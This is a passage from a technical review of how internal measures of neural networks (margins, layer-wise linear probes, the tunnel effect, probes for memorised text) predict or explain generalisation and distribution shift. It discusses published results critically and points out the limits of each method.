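Ordinary input margins predict the generalisation gap poorly, probably because the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images don't vary. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are always black. A tiny change to them might alter the network's answer, but no test digit will contain that change. Constrained margins allow movement only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most.

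With this restriction, input margins beat both versions of hidden margins on six of the eight tasks. They averaged 27.0 on the competition's final tasks, above the winner's 22.9, but did worse than the winner on tasks 4 and 5. Mouton and colleagues developed the method without using the final tasks, which makes this result more convincing.

This counts against Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues' conclusion that margins from several layers are crucial, although the comparison is not exact because a regression on 20 numbers can use information that a single average misses. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) concludes that ordinary input margins often fail where hidden margins succeed, but that hidden margins take more effort to calibrate. One difficulty is choosing which layers to use. On task 4, the correlation was 0.80 for the first hidden layer and 0.27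 for the average over all layers, while on task 1 the average did better, with 0.78 against 0.58.

Constrained margins were hard to compare across networks of different depths. On task 1, networks with two convolutional layers followed a different trend from those with six, so the same margin corresponded to different test accuracies depending on depth.

Average margins can also mislead when the training sets differ. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen and colleagues found that mislabelled pictures and Gaussian noise images both had much smaller margins than clean pictures, even though the noise images barely affect test error on MNIST. Suppose clean pictures have an average margin of 2 and a fifth of the training set is noise with an average margin of 0.5. The overall average is then 1.7, which wrongly suggests that the network generalises worse than one trained only on clean pictures. Theunissen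 and colleagues conclude that comparing average margins is fair only if the training sets contain similar proportions of corrupted examples.

### Combining weights with activations

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that activations alone are not enough to tell memorising networks from generalising ones. They look at the product w_ij a_j, the contribution of node j in one layer to the sum at node i in the next. In a layer with n inputs, they call a connection significant if

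|w_ij a_j| > n Σ_k w_ik a_k.

For each class, they record how often each connection is significant, then calculate how much these frequencies differ between classes. The table shows the average differences between classes for Inception v3 on ImageNet, using this measure and two others that leave out the weights.

| Measure | Untrained | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant connections | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.365 |
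| Output probabilities | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.073 |
| Distance between activations | 13.6 | 29.6 | 15.7 |

The network trained on random labels looks almost untrained when measured by significant connections, while the one trained on true labels stands out clearly. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. However, the distance between activations was largest for the network trained on random labels. Output probabilities ranked the three Inception networks sensibly but failed for a vision transformer, where the classes differed more before training than after.

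The broader claim about activations does not follow. Waagen and colleagues' tree-based statistic used only activations, yet it clearly distinguished networks trained on random labels by comparing training and validation images.

The formula also makes it unclear what the new measure adds. The sum on the right-hand side is the total input to node i. When that sum is negative, every connection to the node counts as significant. When it is positive, hardly any do, because a single contribution would have to exceed n times the total. If the published formula matches the code, the measure mostly records whether each node's sum is negative, which is close to the on/off patterns that Davel and colleagues used.

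Another problem is that Khaitan and Banerjee analysed, for each network, the saved version with the highest validation accuracy. With random labels, validation accuracy stays near chance throughout training, so this rule could select a version that had not yet memorised much, which might explain why the random-label network looks untrained. Distinguishing networks trained on random labels from those trained on true labels is also much easier than ranking hundreds of networks that all learned from true labels.

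### The alternative: a few labelled examples

Held-out test data is the obvious alternative to internal measures. If two networks have true test accuracies of 80% and 85% and their mistakes are independent, a test on 100 labelled images will rank them correctly about 82% of the time, and a test on 500 about 98% of the time. Constrained margins ranked about 83% of the competition's pairs correctly. The comparison is rough, because some of those pairs differed by more than 5 points and others by less, but it suggests that a few hundred labelled images would usually be a better guide than any of these measures.

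The competition's organisers seem to have expected this. Their strong baseline was the true gap with noise added, and they thought few entries would beat it.

They argue that a measure based on training data is most useful when examples are so scarce that setting some aside would harm training. A label-free measure such as Rajagopal and colleagues' could help when new images are plentiful but expert labels are expensive, as with medical scans from a new hospital. Even then, users would want to check it on some labelled examples first, because its correlation with accuracy could be positive or negative.

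The organisers also suggest using a good measure as a training target. The evidence for doing this with margins is mixed. Mouton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for larger margins enlarged them but did not significantly improve test accuracy. According to Theunissen and colleagues, the same method improved generalisation when the training labels were noisy. A measure can therefore predict the gap well across existing networks without reliably reducing it when used as a training target.

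### Predicting a gap is not locating it

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues repeated the regression with margins from one layer at a time. Their results would show where the networks overfit if the most predictive layer were also the source of the gap. The table gives the fitted R².

| Margins used | Nine-layer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
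| First hidden layer measured | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| All four | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Taken literally, this would mean that the same architecture overfits in its later layers on CIFAR-10 and in its earlier layers on CIFAR-100. That is possible, but a small margin can't establish it, because the cause could be either the earlier layers, which determine where an example's representation lies, or the later layers, which determine where the boundary runs.

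How well a measure predicts the generalisation gap also depends on how the networks differ. Suppose repairing layer 2 would remove 10 points from every network's gap, while repairing layer 4 would remove between 0 and 5 points, depending on the network. Layer 2 contributes more to the gap in every network, but only layer 4 helps to explain why some gaps are larger than others. A measure taken at layer 4 could therefore rank the networks perfectly while drawing attention away from the larger problem at layer 2.

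The regression weights are no better as a guide. In the CIFAR-100 networks, the upper quartile and upper limit of the first hidden layer's margins had weights of −14.3 and +9.95. These two margin statistics tend to rise and fall together, so their contributions mostly cancel, and neither weight shows the effect of changing that layer.

Internal measures could still help to choose which layer to investigate. To test this, one could rewind or retrain the worst-scoring layer in each of many networks, do the same to a randomly chosen layer, and compare how much the gap shrinks without test accuracy falling. None of these network comparisons included such a test.

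## Large pretrained image and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one small dataset from scratch and then classified new examples from the same source. People usually apply a large pretrained model to something different, such as other classes, another style of picture, or the same classes in a different mix. Its extra error there has two parts:

error on the new data − training error = (test error − training error) + (error on the new data − test error).

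The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second, which can be much larger, is the effect of the change in the data (distribution shift).

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. When the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training set, the network's test accuracy was 98.1%, so its generalisation gap was at most about 2 points. On the worst combination, its accuracy was only 74.9%.

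### Retraining only the read-out

Such a network may never have learned what the birds look like, or it may have learned this but given the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. It rose from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained only on pictures of birds against their usual background.

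They therefore kept all the layers, discarded the read-out, and fitted a new linear one to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows accuracies (%) before and after this change. The last two datasets contain text, and for those the network was BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Dataset and task | Misleading feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
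| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mentions of groups such as Muslims | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The averages fell because the misleading feature helps when the mix of examples is the same as in training. The original read-out had learned a rule that worked on new data from the same source, which is different from memorising individual examples.

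Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the weights given to the features, not in the features themselves. The evidence is strong for Waterbirds and CelebA, but two of their other results show limits to this conclusion. In one, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in training, a new read-out could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy.

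The other result concerns an ImageNet network's preference for texture over shape. On pictures where the two conflicted, the network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training the whole network on pictures without the usual textures raised this to 81.4%. Retraining only the read-out on those pictures achieved about a fifth of that increase, reaching 34.0%.

### Classifiers on earlier layers

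Information missing from a network's last representation may still be present in an earlier one. Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (OOD means "out of distribution"), using publicly available networks with frozen weights. The read-out normally receives the output of the penultimate layer. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer, chose the best layer before the penultimate one, and compared its classifier with a new read-out fitted to the penultimate layer.

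Their datasets covered four kinds of change between training and test data. In Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, the mix of groups changes. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label in training but not in the test. Other datasets add noise or blur, as in corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or change the style of the images, such as by showing ImageNet objects as silhouettes.

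The classifiers learned either from the network's original training data ("zero-shot") or from labelled examples of the new distribution ("few-shot"). The table gives worst-group accuracies (%) for residual networks.

| Dataset | Network | Original data: penultimate / earlier layer | New data: penultimate / earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 79.4 / 87.1 | 92.9 / 93.0 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 56.0 / 82.0 | 88.6 / 89.7 |
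| MultiCelebA | below 20.8 | 20.8 / 46.0 | 76.4 / 79.6 |

Classifiers trained on balanced data from the new distribution did only 0.1 to 3.2 points better with the earlier layer than with the penultimate layer. The penultimate layer therefore still contained nearly all the usable information, as Kirichenko and colleagues argued. Classifiers trained on the original data did 8 to 26 points better with the earlier layer. The representations were the same in both comparisons, so whether the penultimate layer looks inadequate depends on the classifier's training data.

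This is like layer Z in the invented probe example, where a probe fitted to the network's training images missed information that a probe fitted to fresh data could detect. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layers may have memorised the few minority examples. Fitting a new read-out to the same examples would then correct little.

Their distance measurements support this. For each group g, such as blond men, they compared the average squared distance between training and test images with the average among the training images alone:

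sensitivity = |1 − distance(training_g, test_g) / distance(training_g, training_g)|.

If the average squared distance is 10 among the training images and 13 between training and test images, the sensitivity is 0.3. For minority groups, sensitivity was much higher at the penultimate layer than at earlier layers. Uselis and Oh interpret this as sensitivity to distribution shift. But the training and test images come from the same group, so the difference looks more like an ordinary generalisation gap for that group, which the overall average hides because the group is so small.

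The advantage of earlier layers over the penultimate layer was often largest when there were few labels. When fitted on at most 3% of the new data, classifiers on earlier layers scored 5.7 points higher on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. With 25% of the data, they scored 12 points higher on Colored MNIST, 3.6 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on corrupted CIFAR-100. On MultiCelebA, an earlier layer with 20% of the data reached 79.0%, more than the penultimate layer reached with all of it.

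Uselis and Oh used more labels than these percentages suggest, because they chose the layer and the training settings using the rest of the new data, which was 97% of it when they fitted on 3%. For the zero-shot results, they also used labelled examples from the new distribution to choose the layer. A user with only a few new labels would have much less information for choosing the layer, and the best layer varied between datasets.

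The gains were also smaller for other networks and other kinds of change. With plenty of new data, using the earlier layers of vision transformers gained 1.1 points on Colored MNIST and 1.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10, but lost 0.2 on corrupted CIFAR-100. In the zero-shot ImageNet tests, gains were about 2 points for silhouettes and for pictures with conflicting shape and texture, but only 0.3 for drawings and other renditions. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer by its results on the test pictures.

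The last layer performed best on test images from Colored MNIST's training distribution. An earlier layer doing better on changed data is therefore not evidence that the later layers overfit in the usual sense.

### When the later layers lose information

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) make a stronger case against the later layers. They divide a trained network into an "extractor", whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a "tunnel", whose layers compress the resulting representations. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. The probe's accuracy hardly changed through the remaining layers, while the number of directions in which the representations varied appreciably fell to about ten, the number of classes.

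They then fitted new probes to distinguish ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. An outdated read-out cannot explain the fall, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of the new classes. The later layers had either discarded the information or made it harder for a linear probe to read.

In another experiment, a VGG network was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. A new classifier for the first task reached 74.4% accuracy when it used the extractor from the second task directly, but only 56.1% when the representations first passed through the tunnel from the first task.

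This seems to contradict the Waterbirds result, where the last representation was nearly as good as any. The results probably differ because Waterbirds keeps the same two classes, so training encouraged the network to preserve differences between birds, whereas training on CIFAR-10 does not encourage a network to preserve differences between kinds of flower. Colored MNIST fits this explanation too. Colour predicted the training labels better than the digit's shape did, and with plenty of new data, an earlier layer of the residual network beat the penultimate one by 16.8 points.

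If a new read-out on the last layer, fitted to labelled new data, does as well as one on any earlier layer, the old read-out caused the error. If a read-out on an earlier layer does clearly better with the same data, the later layers have made the information less usable. The network's accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases.

The tunnel's layers still contribute to the network's performance. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their initial weights, performance dropped significantly, even though these layers had changed much less during training than the extractor's.

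**Does the tunnel appear in large models?** Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. They measured the share of performance on new datasets that survives to the penultimate layer:

retained = 100 × (accuracy at the penultimate layer / accuracy at the best layer).

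A network whose probes score 60% at the penultimate layer and 80% at the best layer has retained 75% of its best probe score. When retention was averaged over eight new datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Only four retained at least 95%.

Training on more classes, using higher-resolution images and randomly cropping and flipping the training images all weakened the tunnel. Cropping and flipping alone raised the average retained from 64% to 78%. Using a network too large for its task mattered much less in these experiments, although Masarczyk and colleagues had considered it the main cause of the tunnel.

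Among widely used networks pretrained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Harun and colleagues warn against generalising from small datasets. Their results justify the warning, because the strongest tunnels occur in networks trained on small datasets, which take the least compute to study.

Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, asked which layer best separates unseen classes in six pretrained image models. They trained the models further on 15 CIFAR-100 classes, then tested them on five kinds of flower. All six models classified the 15 familiar classes with 92% to 97% accuracy, but a linear probe on the best layer scored between 67% and 90% on the flowers. The probes for the three models with 95% accuracy on the familiar classes scored 67%, 80% and 80%.

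Dyballa and colleagues found that the best layer was in the first third of a vision transformer but at the very end of the Swin Transformer. Each model's best layer was usually the same when they repeated the experiment with Chinese calligraphy, classified by artist. They conclude that the best layer depends on the architecture. The consistency across datasets is good evidence that it depends on the model, but the models were also pretrained differently, so the experiment cannot show that the architecture is responsible.

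Their comparison of familiar and unseen classes is less reliable. One of their measures, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to its class, depends on the number of classes. Random neighbours would give about 0.07 for the 15 familiar classes and 0.20 for the five unseen flower classes. The vision transformer's scores of 0.20 for the familiar classes and 0.36 for the flowers are therefore on different scales, so the higher score doesn't by itself show that the model does better on unseen classes.

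The most recent evidence covers much larger models. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) identifies distribution shift as the main reason deeper layers do worse in pretrained vision transformers. A later study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 datasets and 15 image models with up to 7 billion weights. In models with 307 million weights, probes at the best location scored an average of 1.7 to 4.4 points higher than probes at the end of the last layer, depending on the model family. The gain was almost zero for three of the four families on flower photographs, but between 4 and 8 points on quick line drawings.

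Across datasets, the gain rose with the average error of probes on the last layer (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is already 99.7% accurate can gain at most 0.3 points. In a more convincing test with corrupted pictures, the gain increased and the best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. The gains also shrank with more pretraining, which agrees with Harun and colleagues' finding that varied training data weakens the tunnel.

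### Correct sums inside a model that gives wrong answers

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from small models with known training data. Du and colleagues, whose addition model first learned the rule and then memorised the wrong sums, compared three sets of problems at each layer:

- **Noisy:** training problems with wrong answers, scored against the wrong answers.
- **Corrected:** the same problems, scored against the right answers, which the model never saw.
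- **Validation:** new problems, scored against the right answers.

They examined only the first digit of each answer and applied the model's own read-out to every layer. A fitted probe would have been misleading because it could learn to add the thousands digits itself and get about half of the first digits right, even if the model had done none of the addition.

After the third of the model's four layers, the read-out gave the right digit for about 50% of the memorised problems and the wrong, memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model had therefore started on the correct sum before switching to the memorised digit, but it may not have finished the sum, since adding the thousands digits and ignoring any carry would also give the right digit about 50% of the time.

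The model's outputs show that it could still do the rest of the calculation. When Du and colleagues gave it a memorised problem followed by the correct first digit, it completed the sum with almost perfect accuracy. Changing that one digit was enough to switch the model from giving the memorised answer to applying the rule.

In the second task, which required two facts about people, they used linear probes. At layer 5 of the eight-layer model, a probe identified the right person for more than 30% of the memorised questions, compared with 5% for guessing. The probe was scored on only a fifth of the 320 memorised questions, so the standard error is about 6 points. The result is clearly above chance, but small differences between layers mean little.

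These models reproduced almost all the wrong answers in their training data and still solved almost all the new problems, so memorising hardly harmed generalisation. The later layers turn a partly completed correct answer into the memorised one, so a new problem can go through the same early steps without triggering that change. Only 5% of the training answers were wrong, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as that share rises.

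None of these models was pretrained. To test a larger one, Du and colleagues took the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, reset all its weights and trained it on the addition task. They avoided pretrained weights because the pretraining data might have included the problems or taught the model to add. The larger model also computed the right answer in its early layers and overwrote it later. This extends the finding to a larger network, but not to one that could already add before this training.

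### A signature of memorised text

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) looked directly for memorisation in pretrained language models. Rupa and Andy collected short texts that the models could reproduce, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, and wrote an altered version of each in the same style. For example, they changed "Permission is hereby granted" to "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A probe can easily separate one pair by its wording, so they tested whether the probe could identify a memorised text that was not in its training data.

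For each layer, the procedure was:

1. Put 24 different neutral openings before every text, and record the activations at the last word or word fragment.
2. Set aside one memorised text and its altered version.
3. Fit a linear probe to separate the other memorised texts from their altered versions.
4. Test it on the pair set aside, and repeat until each pair has had its turn.

The accuracy needs comparing with two controls. The first shuffles the training labels, and its accuracy stays near 50%. The second repeats the whole procedure with two altered versions of each text, neither of which the model has memorised. Rupa and Andy subtract the second control's accuracy:

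memorisation-specific gap = accuracy(memorised or altered) − accuracy(first altered version or second).

This has nothing to do with the generalisation gap. The table gives its average over the layers and its highest value.

| Model | Weights | Memorised texts | Average | Highest (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 (21) |
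| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 (11) |

The second control matters because any consistent difference in wording between two sets of texts can let a probe beat shuffled labels without detecting memorisation. In the middle layers, this control reached about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B. If a probe on Mistral-7B scored 0.95, comparing it with shuffled labels would suggest an effect of 0.45, but 0.30 of that would also appear between two sets of texts the model had not memorised.

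The second control does not rule out that the probe detects how predictable a text is, whether or not the model memorised it. The memorised texts are much more predictable to the model than either altered version, because Rupa and Andy selected them for that. The probe also classified as memorised some code snippets meant as unmemorised controls. Rupa and Andy count these as correct detections because several were highly predictable to the model, but a probe that detected only predictability would flag them too. A better control would use equally predictable texts that were not in the training data.

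An untrained Pythia-70M, which cannot have memorised anything, had an average gap of +0.188, nearly three fifths of the trained model's +0.323 on the same seven texts. The averages in the table therefore cannot be read as amounts of memorisation.

The later layers provide better evidence, because the untrained model's gap fell from +0.327 in the first layer to −0.042 in the last, while the trained model's was still +0.241 there. On 30 texts that Rupa and Andy had confirmed were in Pythia's training data, the gap peaked at +0.413, and leaving out any one text hardly changed it. But 28 of the 30 came from the code-hosting site GitHub, so the signature may be specific to that kind of material.

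The location of the signature is much less certain than its existence. With seven texts, the gap in Pythia-70M peaked at layer 4. Adding one more text, a standard first line of Python scripts, moved the peak to layer 6 and more than doubled the gap there. Across four Pythia models of different sizes, the peak ranged from 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

Rupa and Andy also removed the probe's direction at layer 4. The gap fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the model continued to recite the texts, and the probability of each word or fragment fell by at most about 11%. They conclude that the signature and the ability to recite a text depend on separable directions. In Jiang's experiments, however, removing a single direction often left a second copy of the same information in place, so this conclusion should be treated with caution.

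### What is harder in pretrained models

**Unknown training data.** Comparing a probe's training and test scores requires knowing which examples the network learned from, and outsiders cannot find this out for most large models. Rupa and Andy could check Pythia's training texts because its training collection is public. For Mistral-7B, they had to infer memorisation from how well the model predicted each text, but a text can also be predictable because it is repetitive or because the model has seen many similar ones.

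Test examples may have been in the pretraining data. Odonnat and colleagues point out that pretraining collections typically include the flower and pet photographs on which the last layer did best. High accuracy on these photographs may reflect familiarity as well as generalisation. Choosing unseen classes is also difficult. Dyballa and colleagues picked flowers because they believed that ImageNet had no classes for flower species, but their five test classes included orchids, and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is an orchid, the yellow lady's slipper.

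**Blurred boundaries between layers.** In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream:

h_{l+1} = h_l + attention_l + feedforward_l.

The attention part gathers information from other positions in the input, and the feedforward part processes each position separately. A "layer 12 probe" could read the stream, what either part adds to it, or a step inside either part. Odonnat and colleagues compared eight such places in every layer. Choosing the best place within the last layer generally helped more than choosing the best layer while always reading the stream. The activations inside the feedforward part were the best choice for 65% of the combinations of image model and dataset. However, they usually contain more features than the stream, which gives a probe more freedom.

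The score inside one of these parts can be low even when the network still has the information, because the stream can carry the information past that part. Later layers can also rebuild information that an earlier layer no longer has. After Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the stream at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the memorisation signature had partly returned by layer 6.
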